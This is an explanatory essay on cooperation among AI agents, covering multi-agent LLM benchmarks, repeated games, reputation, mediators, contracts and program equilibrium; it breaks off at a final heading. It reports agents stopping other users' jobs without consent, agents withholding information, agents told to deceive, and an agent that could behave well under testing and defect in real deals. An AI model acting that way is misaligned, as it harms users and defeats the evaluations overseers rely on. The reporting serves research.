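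Yuan and colleagues found that identical agents can also have the opposite problem. In their tests, two copies of a model had to collect eight objects. When the copies had to pick different objects, they succeeded in 41% of runs, and asking each to predict the other's choice raised this to 73%. When both had to pick the same object at the same time, prediction lowered their success from 97% to 87%. When several objects were equally obvious, the copies sometimes settled on different ones, and each then acted on a wrong guess about the other.

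In the dining philosophers problem, a classic computer science puzzle, agents that all make the same reasonable move can block one another. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had language-model agents play this game, moving simultaneously and without talking. The agents deadlocked in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13% for agents that moved at random. With Gemini, one round of messages before each move made almost no difference, but three rounds prevented deadlock in all 20 runs. So did a rule that even-numbered agents reach to the right first and odd-numbered agents to the left. Neither remedy changed the agents' incentives or put anyone in charge, though the researchers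 had to supply the rule.

Some failures have none of the three causes. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten agents to maximise the group's revenue and let them share information without losing anything by it. Groups running on OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, completed only 17% of the tasks that perfect cooperation would have allowed. When software answered every request for information automatically, the figure rose to 95%, so the agents knew how to ask for what they needed and use it. When software made the requests and the agents answered them, the figure was 15%. The agents were withholding information although they gained nothing by it. Groups using the weaker o3-mini reached 50%, and across eight models the researchers found no clear relation between general ability and cooperation. Giving agents a small bonus for sharing improved the results of models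 that had been withholding information.

### One agent for everyone, or one each?

In most of these experiments the agents play for points. *Worse Together*, by Paliskara and colleagues, tests situations closer to everyday use. It covers 77 scenarios and up to five models across four environments, one of which is the overnight computing budget. Each user has a separate request, the users share no common goal, and the resource is too small to satisfy everyone. In each environment, the paper compares a single agent, called the coordinator, with a team of separate agents that can message one another. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the environments.

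| Shared resource | Measure of success | Coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of completed jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code to a software release | Value of the code added in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

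In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did.

With the computing budget, fewer agents took any action as teams grew. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Larger teams also used more of the budget on jobs that never finished. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a good group score can hide a loss to the users whose jobs the agents stopped.

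In the group bookings, the trouble was often an unread message. In at least 94% of runs, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in view when ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs. Agents that had seen the request honoured it far more often than those that had not. They still often overrode one another, and in most runs at least one agent edited the order against the request.

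More messages did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded more often without direct messages (81%) than with them (70%), since they could still read one another's notes on each patient. Missing information was not the main reason for their failures. The facts about some urgent patients were scattered over several calls. When Opus 5 agents failed to book these patients in time, the agent handling the case had all the facts more than half the time.

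Several remedies closed much or all of these gaps without central control, while every user kept a separate agent, which suggests that independence itself did not cause them. At the clinic, the researchers told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%, though a coordinator with the same instructions might have improved too. In the release queue, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's priorities achieved about 97% of the best possible value without a leader.

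The group bookings offer the most direct test, because the researchers tried both a central remedy and a better way of communicating. They reran some runs in which Opus 5 teams had failed. With no changes, 46% of the reruns honoured the request. Letting only one agent place the order raised this to 47%, and blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73%.

Most of the gap therefore reflects how today's agents communicate and set priorities, rather than their independence. The computing budget is a harder case. There the researchers added a leader to the Claude teams, and even a leader that could only give advice improved the results at every team size. But the researchers had told the other agents to follow the leader's decisions. The most successful leaders were also told to rank jobs strictly by value and to treat giving a user nothing as a normal outcome. An agent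 whose user gets nothing has a reason to reject the leader's decision, and on an open network, where agents have different principals and no common instructions, it would be free to do so.

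## What makes cooperation pay when nobody can command it?

Agents that are free to reject a leader's decision will cooperate only if each of them gains by it. In a single prisoner's dilemma, none of them does, so the situation has to change. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four changes that leave agents free to defect but can make cooperation an equilibrium, where no agent gains by defecting alone. Agents can play the same partner repeatedly, see the past conduct of partners they have never met, hand their decision to a mediator, or sign contracts to pay one another.

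### Repetition

An agent that defects today may lose its partner's cooperation tomorrow. The harshest version of this threat is the grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting forever. Suppose two agents use it in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and an agent that defects alone gets 5. After each round, they play another with probability δ (delta).

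An agent that always cooperates can expect a total of

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

If it defects in the first round, it gets 5 once. Its partner then retaliates in every later round, and the best it can do is defect as well and get 1 each time. Its expected total is

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when the first total is no smaller than the second, which simplifies to

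δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

The top of the fraction, 5 − 3, is what an agent gains by defecting once against a partner that cooperates. The bottom, 5 − 1, is how much more a defector gets from a partner that still cooperates than from one that has stopped. The threshold rises with a bigger temptation and falls with a harsher punishment. With δ at 0.8, the game lasts five rounds on average, and an agent can expect 15 from cooperating and 9 from defecting. With δ at 0.3, it can expect 4.3 and 5.4. The same formula applies to an agent that is certain to play again but values the next round at only a fraction δ of the current one, so game theorists call this threshold a condition on patience.

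Cooperation breaks down if the agents know which round is the last. They have no reason to cooperate in that round, because no retaliation can follow. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round. The same problem arises when an agent's partners know that its owner will switch it off on Friday.

Permanent retaliation is also fragile, since a single mistake ends cooperation for good. Around 1980, Axelrod ran two tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit for tat, submitted by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won both and was the simplest program entered. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Tit for tat can never outscore its partner in a match, because it never defects first. It won on total points by doing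 well with the many programs that would cooperate with it, so its success depended partly on which other programs were entered. But if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, and they keep exploiting each other in turn, averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), language models played this game with the same payoffs and could message each other. They cooperated 89% to 95% of the time through round 15. The researchers first scored the models as if they had known when the game would end, which would have made this cooperation a mistake. They later corrected this because nobody had told the models how long the game would last.

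### The folk theorem

The calculation above is one case of the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Under the theorem, if players are patient enough, almost any average payoffs that the game can produce are possible in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself with everyone else against it. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) credits Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin with the version for players who discount the future, published in 1986.

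The folk theorem shows that agents can cooperate without a ruler, but it gives no reason to expect that they will, because it supports bad outcomes as well as good ones. If both agents always defect, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, however patient it is. One agent can also exploit the other indefinitely. Suppose A defects in every second round while B always cooperates, so that A averages 4 per round and B averages 1.5. A threatens to defect forever if B ever defects. B would then get only 1 per round, so B does best to keep cooperating when the chance of another round is at least 85%.

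Retaliation also depends on knowing who defected. Agents that see only unreliable signs of each other's actions can collect evidence before retaliating. In *Test-then-Punish* (2026), each player runs a statistical test on its observations and retaliates only when the test indicates that someone has departed from the agreed behaviour. This is enough to recover a version of the folk theorem.

Blame is harder to assign when an agent acts through others. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) analyses language models that compete by advising clients. In one example, three models each advise most of the clients in one group and a tenth of those in each of the other two. If clients in a group change their behaviour, all three models can tell that one of them has changed its advice, but not which one. The paper proves that patient models can still sustain nearly any outcome that gives each of them at least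 its worst-case payoff. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) reviews other versions of the theorem, for players who see only their neighbours' moves. One version assumes that the players can also send messages to everyone.

### Reputation

Repeated interaction does little to sustain cooperation between two agents that will never meet again, which may be the usual case in a large population. But an agent that cheats a stranger may still suffer if its later partners find out.

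Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, study this with a donation game. In each round, the game pairs agents at random. One of the pair, the donor, can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. The donor becomes a recipient in the next round, with a different partner, and no pair ever meets twice. If every agent gives only to those with a clean record, a donor that pays c now can expect b one round later. With the next round worth a fraction δ of this one, giving pays when

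δb ≥ c, or δ ≥ c / b

If a gift takes 1 unit from the donor and is worth 4 to the recipient, giving is in an agent's interest as long as it values the next round at least a quarter as much as the current one. But this holds only if other agents learn about refusals. When the donor and recipient alone know what happened, the only equilibrium is for nobody to give.

In the experiments, recipients could post public messages about donors, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Across eight language models, all from 2025 or earlier, this gossip consistently increased cooperation, and the agents gradually shut out those that kept refusing to give. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to give only when a good reputation would benefit them. Some ordinary chat models gave even when they had nothing to gain. GPT-4o Mini, for example, donated 36% of the time without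 gossip.

The system fails if recipients lie or donors ignore what they read. Zhu and colleagues found that their agents could filter out some false messages by checking them against their own experience, but an agent has no experience of a partner it has never met. People may also keep quiet about bad conduct. Friedman and Resnick (2001) report in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that users of the auction site eBay hesitated to leave negative feedback in case they received it in return. After one purchase went wrong by accident, the seller sent the buyer a cheque for more than the price and asked the buyer not to post a negative comment.

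Honest agents can disagree too, because they have seen different things. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) note that such disagreement can undermine cooperation, and that agents who pool their opinions may all settle on a wrong one. Wu and Silva simulated learning agents that formed opinions of the agents they could see and averaged these opinions with their neighbours'. An agent's reputation affected its reward. In one of the games, Harvest, agents share a commons where apples stop growing back if the agents pick all those in an area, and agents can temporarily knock one another out of play. In earlier experiments, agents had learned to save the apples by knocking out their competitors. Agents earned more reward, fought less and harvested more sustainably when opinions spread between them.

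An observer must also decide how to judge an agent that refuses to help a known cheat. If every refusal damages an agent's reputation, nobody will want to punish cheats. To excuse justified refusals, the observer must know the record of the agent that was refused, and perhaps the records of that agent's earlier partners. Such rules work well in theory when everyone sees the same facts. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), Hilbe and colleagues showed in 2018 that the best-known of these rules can become unstable when observations are private, noisy and incomplete.

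### New names

Reputation also depends on agents keeping their names. On the internet, a cheat can often discard a bad record by opening a new account, and software can do this more easily than a person. Friedman and Resnick worked out how much cooperation is still possible if new names are free.

In one model, players meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player and mutual defection 0. After every round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players. Everyone can see the full record of every name. If players can't change names, they can sustain cooperation by defecting against anyone who misbehaved in the previous round. If they can change names freely, a player can defect and then return under a new name as a newcomer whom others trust.

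Friedman and Resnick's solution imposes dues on newcomers, who cooperate with established players while those players defect against them some of the time. A player with a good record would then lose by changing its name, because it would owe the dues again. If players usually stay for a long time, the dues reduce each player's total payoff by about half a unit. When a tenth of the players leave each round, the average payoff is still about 95% of what full cooperation would bring. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does much better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes.

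Free names are therefore less damaging than they seem, although honest newcomers have to accept worse treatment at first. This would be a bigger problem among AI agents if many of them existed for only a few tasks, because more of them would be newcomers at any given time. An entry fee could replace the worse treatment, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats might keep poor agents out. Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person a single permanent pseudonym, which requires a trusted body to check that nobody gets two.

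Dues also don't stop an agent that is about to leave from defecting in its last round. It has no further use for its reputation unless it can sell its name to a successor.

### Mediators

A mediator can make cooperation worthwhile even between strangers who will meet only once. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define a mediator as a reliable entity that can ask agents for the right to play on their behalf. It announces in advance what it will do in every case, and each agent decides whether to delegate its move or play for itself.

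*Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (Tennenholtz, 2008) applies this to the prisoner's dilemma. The mediator publishes a plan to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for the delegating agent if only one does. With the payoffs used here, the agents face the following game.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
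| **A delegates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

A gets at least as much by delegating as by defecting, and more if B also delegates. Delegating always gives A more than cooperating directly. Since the same is true for B, both can safely delegate, and each gets 3. A doesn't have to trust B, because the mediator defects for A unless B has also delegated. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because an agent neither gains nor loses by delegating alone.

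A mediator has power only over agents that delegate their move to it, whereas Hobbes's sovereign also has power over those who would rather not obey. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) defines the mediator so that the action of an agent that does not delegate always goes through unchanged. The mediator can't forbid anything, fine anyone or change its plan after the agents have chosen. An agent that doesn't delegate may do badly, but only because the mediator defects on behalf of its partner, which the partner could have done itself.

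The difference could narrow in practice if every agent delegated every decision to the same mediator, because one party would then make all the moves. Each agent could still leave before the next round, but if only one left, it would get 1 instead of 3. The mediator's power would then depend on who wrote the plan and whether the agents could switch to another one.

Mediation also relies on a third party that keeps to its plan, can tell who has delegated and can act for them. A mediator that secretly favoured one side could cooperate for A and defect for B. A program on a blockchain could make such cheating difficult, but only for actions the program can carry out itself, such as transferring digital money. *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (2013) describes an algorithm that lets players simulate a mediator among themselves, even if some are hostile. But that mediator only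 recommends actions, and advice alone can't solve a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent still gains by defecting.

### Contracts

Some mediators only promise payments. In another of Tennenholtz's examples, two agents each choose between a fast service provider and a slow one. An agent that has a provider to itself gets 6 from the fast one or 4 from the slow one, and these amounts halve if both choose the same provider. The mediator promises to pay the first agent 10 if both choose the fast provider, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. The first agent then does best by choosing the fast provider, and the second by choosing the slow one, whatever the other does. They end up on different providers, so the mediator pays nothing.

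The promises cost the mediator nothing only because the outcome they select was already an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium, so the mediator would have to pay each agent at least 2 in every round to bring its payoff up to the 5 it could get by defecting. A contract avoids this expense by making defectors pay the other player.

Suppose the agents agree that anyone who defects owes the other 2.5.

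| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **A defects** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 2.5 in compensation by cooperating and 1 by defecting, since the two payments then cancel out. Cooperation is now the best choice whatever the other agent does. The payment has to be more than 2 so that it exceeds both the gain from defecting against a cooperator (5 − 3 = 2) and the gain from defecting against a defector (1 − 0 = 1). Each agent has a reason to sign, because it gets 3 with the contract and 1 without it. If both keep to the contract, no money changes hands.

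Requiring both agents to sign a contract matters. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that agents who each announce their own payments, without needing the other's consent, will not cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Contracts also need something that both sides value and can transfer. Compensation doesn't help a loser who cares only about an object that money can't replace. A contract can also divide the gains very unequally, since an agent may accept almost any terms that leave it better off than mutual defection.

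### Who enforces the payment?

A defector that owes 2.5 would rather keep it. If nobody can make it pay, the contract is just another promise.

The other agent could refuse to deal with the defector until it pays. Paying costs the defector 2.5 now and restores a relationship worth 3 per round instead of 1, which is worthwhile only if δ is at least 2.5 / 4.5 (about 0.56). Repetition alone needed only 0.5, so a contract backed solely by the threat of ending the relationship takes slightly more patience than no contract. But the contract lets an agent that defected by mistake make amends. Among strangers, reputation can supply the threat, though false reports and new names can undermine it.

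The agents could instead each deposit 2.5 with a third party before they play. The third party returns the deposit to a cooperator and gives a defector's deposit to its partner. This kind of arrangement could also allow the stalled sale between the ferry agent and the weather agent to go ahead. The ferry agent would pay a third party, which would pass the money on when the forecasts arrived. The third party needs power only over the deposits, so it need not be a central controller, and different pairs of agents can use different third parties.

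But someone still has to decide whether an agent defected. Friedman and Resnick objected to bonds because a central authority would have to judge when a player had forfeited its bond, and many people on the internet distrusted such authorities. They also thought that escrow services, which hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive, cost too much per transaction. Software can now cheaply perform the simplest checks, such as whether a file arrived on time. But an agent or person has to judge whether a legal opinion is any good, and that judge can be biased or bribed. Contracts without a central authority are therefore most plausible for small, standard trades that a machine can check. For other trades, agents need courts, arbitrators that both sides accept, or some other way to make promises binding, such as showing each other their programs.

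### CoopEval

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can support cooperation among rational agents, then tested how well they work with language models in four games. One was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which gives the same patience threshold of 0.5. Another was a three-player public goods game. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put more money into a business, and its owner decides whether to share the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other, until both charge the minimum price. Cooperation in this game means both keep their prices high, which benefits the sellers but not their customers.

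The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Newer models have since replaced them. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and tried every combination of models. In the repetition and reputation conditions, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and agents could see the last three rounds.

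In CoopEval, nearly all the models defected almost every time when there was no mechanism to support cooperation, whether or not they used reasoning. Earlier studies, by contrast, had found that reasoning models cooperated less than others, which suggested that reasoning itself made models selfish. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model in CoopEval, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about a fifth of the time. Defecting is the correct choice for a player that wants only its own points, so these results are better evidence of what the models understood than of their character.

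The table shows average earnings on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the simulated result if users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 32% | Not measured |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners as well | 23% | Not measured |
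| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Repetition worked much better between two players than among three. It reached 77% in the prisoner's dilemma but only 33% in the public goods game, where an agent can't punish a free-rider without also withholding its contribution from the third player. Contracts reached 88% in the public goods game, perhaps because a payment can target the free-rider alone.

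Reputation did worst. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in its last round than with one that had no record, and giving them more information about past partners made the results worse. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, even though they then had less reason to protect their reputations. The agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiments made better use of reputation, possibly because they read messages that judged each agent's conduct, while those in CoopEval had to interpret long lists of moves. Zhu and colleagues found that simple good-or-bad labels could not fully replace such messages.

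The last column of the table is encouraging because competition between models made cooperation more common under these mechanisms, whereas without one it drove out the more cooperative models. Willis and colleagues had found that selfish strategies spread through large groups when users copied whoever earned the most, but their players were anonymous and couldn't single out a free-rider. CoopEval's largest group had only three players, so it doesn't show whether its results would hold among hundreds of agents.

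The agents wrote the rules for mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed a mediator by stating what the mediator would do for any number of delegating players, or a contract by naming a payment for each action. The agents then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the one with the most votes took effect, with ties broken at random. Each agent could still refuse to delegate, and a contract applied only if everyone signed it.

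Most of the proposals were sound. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. In the public goods game, under 94% of the proposed contracts, no agent could gain by defecting, whatever the others did. In most settings, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which helps explain why mediators scored lower than contracts in the equal mix.

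Some agents did better under the contracts than others. In the public goods game, Qwen averaged 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 it would have earned if everyone had contributed. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have had if nobody had contributed, though its results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

These scores show that language models can design and accept good rules, but the experiment did not test enforcement. The researchers' software carried out each mediator's plan and made every payment automatically, so no agent could benefit from a contract and then refuse to pay. Repetition needed no such enforcement, so its 99% is the most relevant result for agents on an open network, provided they meet the same partners again.

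## Can agents trust each other by reading each other's programs?

Agents that will never meet again cannot rely on repeated dealings to sustain cooperation, and contracts and mediators need a third party that both sides trust. Software agents may also be able to read each other's programs before deciding what to do. If an agent could see from its partner's program that the partner would cooperate, it would not need to know the partner's history or threaten to punish defection.

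*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) turned this idea into a game. Each player submits a program, which receives the text of the other player's program and then chooses a move. In a program equilibrium, no player can gain by replacing only their own program. In the paper's example, two programmers each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Each would most like to keep their own space closed while the other opens theirs, so they face a prisoner's dilemma.

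### Matching the text

Two agents can cooperate even in a game they play only once if each submits a short program that cooperates when the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Suppose A submits this program, and the payoffs are the same as in the earlier examples. If B submits the same text, both cooperate and B gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects, and B gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. So when both submit this program, B has no reason to change its program, and neither does A.

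In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, an agent can switch to defecting while its partner's move stays the same. When agents read each other's programs, an agent has to change its program to switch, and the partner's program reads that change before it moves, so the partner's move can change too.

But the method is very brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the two programs will defect if one copy has an added comment, even though the comment doesn't affect how it runs. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, expected a population of such programs to resemble "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". An agent could carry a list of other programs to cooperate with, but its designer would have to choose them in advance, and on an open network most agents would be missing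 from most lists.

### Proving that the other will cooperate

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that responds to what other programs do, however they are written. Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

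It is harder to see what two FairBots do when they meet, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with the code. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the question. We can call the two FairBots A and B, and let S be the statement that both cooperate.

1. The code shows that if there is a proof that A cooperates, B will find it and cooperate. The same holds with A and B exchanged.
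2. A proof of S would prove that each of them cooperates, so both would then cooperate. In other words, if S is provable, S is true.
3. According to Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove "if S is provable, S is true" can also prove S.
4. A proof of S therefore exists. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

The third step can be proved, though it looks circular. The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L is provable, S is true." If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical. Combining L with the fact that L is provable gives a proof of S, so S is true by step 2. This argument shows that if L is provable, S is true, which is L itself. So the system has proved L, and S follows.

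Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. But FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, which earns it 3 when defecting would earn it 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate. An agent that lets others read its program can therefore be exploited if it cooperates with everyone.

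### The limits of proof

FairBot can search for a proof indefinitely, but a real program has to stop. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that consider only proofs up to a fixed length. A suspicious program, which is a limited version of FairBot, defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. A trusting program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. With a high enough limit, they behave as follows.

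| Programs | Result |
|---|---|
| Two suspicious programs | Both cooperate |
| Two trusting programs | Both defect |
| One of each | The suspicious program defects and the trusting program cooperates |

The trusting programs defect because Löb's theorem applies equally to proofs of defection. A designer who wanted a friendly agent might easily choose the trusting program and get one that defects.

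*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the mixed case, previously an open problem, for one proof system. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. The suspicious program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. A proof-checking program has verified this result.

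Finding proofs can take a lot of computation. Suppose a program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. If it can only check proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. A limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be more than enough. But the programs that Critch and colleagues describe try every possible string in alphabetical order, which is feasible only for the shortest proofs. Practical proof software searches more efficiently, though Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, note that no method can verify the behaviour of every possible program. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. Analysing the code worked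 so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played at random.

An agent could instead run the other program to see what it does, but two agents that simulate each other would never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that occasionally cooperates without running the other program, and otherwise copies what the other program does against it. If it cooperates automatically 5% of the time, two copies go through 20 nested runs on average before one of them does so, and each program further up the chain then copies that move. The drawback is that the program also cooperates 5% of the time with one that always defects. The method doesn't generally work for three or more players, although *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proposes a more general version.

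### When language models write the programs

A language model can predict what a program will do without proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by name. These models are now well out of date, and newer ones may do better. But nobody had written the strategies to mislead a reader, as a dishonest agent might.

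Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. A match had ten rounds, and in each round the two programs played ten moves of the prisoner's dilemma. Before writing a new program, an agent saw its opponent's previous one. The new program could read the opponent's current code as it ran. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive where it helped.

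The deceptive agents did not score much more than their opponents. All three types did best against the cooperative type, which lost only moderately to the other two. In simulated populations where the more successful types spread, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In another game, where agents gathered coins on a grid and could hurt each other by taking coins of the wrong colour, the plain score-maximisers always took over.

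During play, the programs inspected their opponents' code much more in the first round than afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which need only the record of past moves. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repetition, so the experiment is weak evidence about agents that meet only once.

### Strategies in plain English

Glass's experiment is closer to a single meeting. It uses short documents in ordinary language instead of programs. One player, the dictator, receives 60 units and either shares them equally with a recipient or keeps them all. A language model reads both players' documents and applies the dictator's strategy to the recipient. Nine strategies played every possible pairing in both roles. The table shows the top three strategies and the two that ignored their partner.

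| Strategy | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | Share with those who would share with me | 59.1 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | Share with cooperators, unless they are too generous to others | 59.0 |
| **Chivalry** | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| **Generous** | Always share | 48.1 |
| **Selfish** | Always take | 40.4 |

The scoring favours sharing because each extra unit is worth less than the one before. A dictator who shares loses 0.68 points, while the recipient gains 3.43. Glass found that conditional sharing still won with other payoffs, as long as half the units were worth more than half the value of all of them.

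The first judge was Claude Opus 4.6. Two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with it on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions. This suggests that agents can make their intentions clear without mathematics. But the judge also had to make choices that the documents left open. For example, if two Mirrors meet, their rule allows both to share or both to take. Opus 4.6 chose sharing because it considered the rule cooperative in spirit, but a less charitable judge could have chosen taking under the same rule.

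Well-meaning strategies can also clash. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous, because Generous supports selfish players. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous. Cooperation coalition and Chivalry therefore take from each other, even though both reward cooperation and punish selfishness. In simulated populations under strong competition, about 80% of starting mixes led to a group that included Cooperation coalition and had almost no Generous players. In the other 20%, Chivalry and Generous both survived. Almost everyone shared in both outcomes, so which strategy won made little difference to how much players shared.

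### Too many equilibria

Agents can cooperate by reading each other's programs, but this doesn't determine the terms. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for programs that allows much the same range of outcomes as the folk theorem for repeated games, even when the players meet only once and have no patience.

The one-sided deal described earlier, in which B always cooperates and A cooperates only half the time, is therefore possible here too. If both agents submit the same program, which carries out this deal and defects against any other text, B will not change its program, because it would then get at most 1 instead of 1.5. If A could publish this program first and could not withdraw it, B's best reply would be to accept the deal.

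Barasz and colleagues note that in games with several good outcomes, programs like FairBot still have to bargain over which one to choose. They expect this to be harder with three agents, where any two might agree to split a prize and leave the third with nothing.

### Is the published program the one that runs?

All these results assume that the text an agent shows is the program that chooses its move. In the experiments, the researchers' software enforced this. On an open network, an agent could publish FairBot but run a program that always defects.

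Duclaux and colleagues studied the case where each agent can change its action without changing what its partner sees. They proved that every equilibrium in which the agents choose their programs without randomising leads to an outcome that was already an equilibrium without transparency. In the prisoner's dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection. Testing an agent's behaviour doesn't remove the problem if the agent can tell a test from a real deal, because it can cooperate in the test and defect later.

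Blockchains and sealed hardware could help agents verify each other's programs. A blockchain program runs as published, and sealed hardware can certify which program it is running, though the other agent must then trust the hardware's maker. But if an agent is built on a language model, even an accurate copy of its program may be of little use. Lin and colleagues describe a neural network's policy as a huge list of numbers that other agents cannot interpret. Knowing that two agents have identical weights would also prove little, since copies of one model can have opposite goals.

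Lin and colleagues, like Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, have the model write a short program that acts in its place, so the partner can read the program and doesn't need to understand the model. Like contracts, such programs suit narrow decisions that a machine can check. For anything broader, the program would have to call the model again, and nobody can tell what the model will do by reading it.

Partial information about another agent's program may sometimes be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight simple programs, each of which received a clue about which program it faced. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty that the clue removed. When a program had to be 80% confident before cooperating, every equilibrium at 47% transparency was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs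 that needed only 50% confidence could cooperate at 14% or 7% transparency, depending on the kind of clue, while programs that needed certainty required full transparency.

The sudden jump depends on an unproved assumption about how long certain proofs must be. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that eight programs of a few lines each are very different from language models.

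### Cooperation against outsiders

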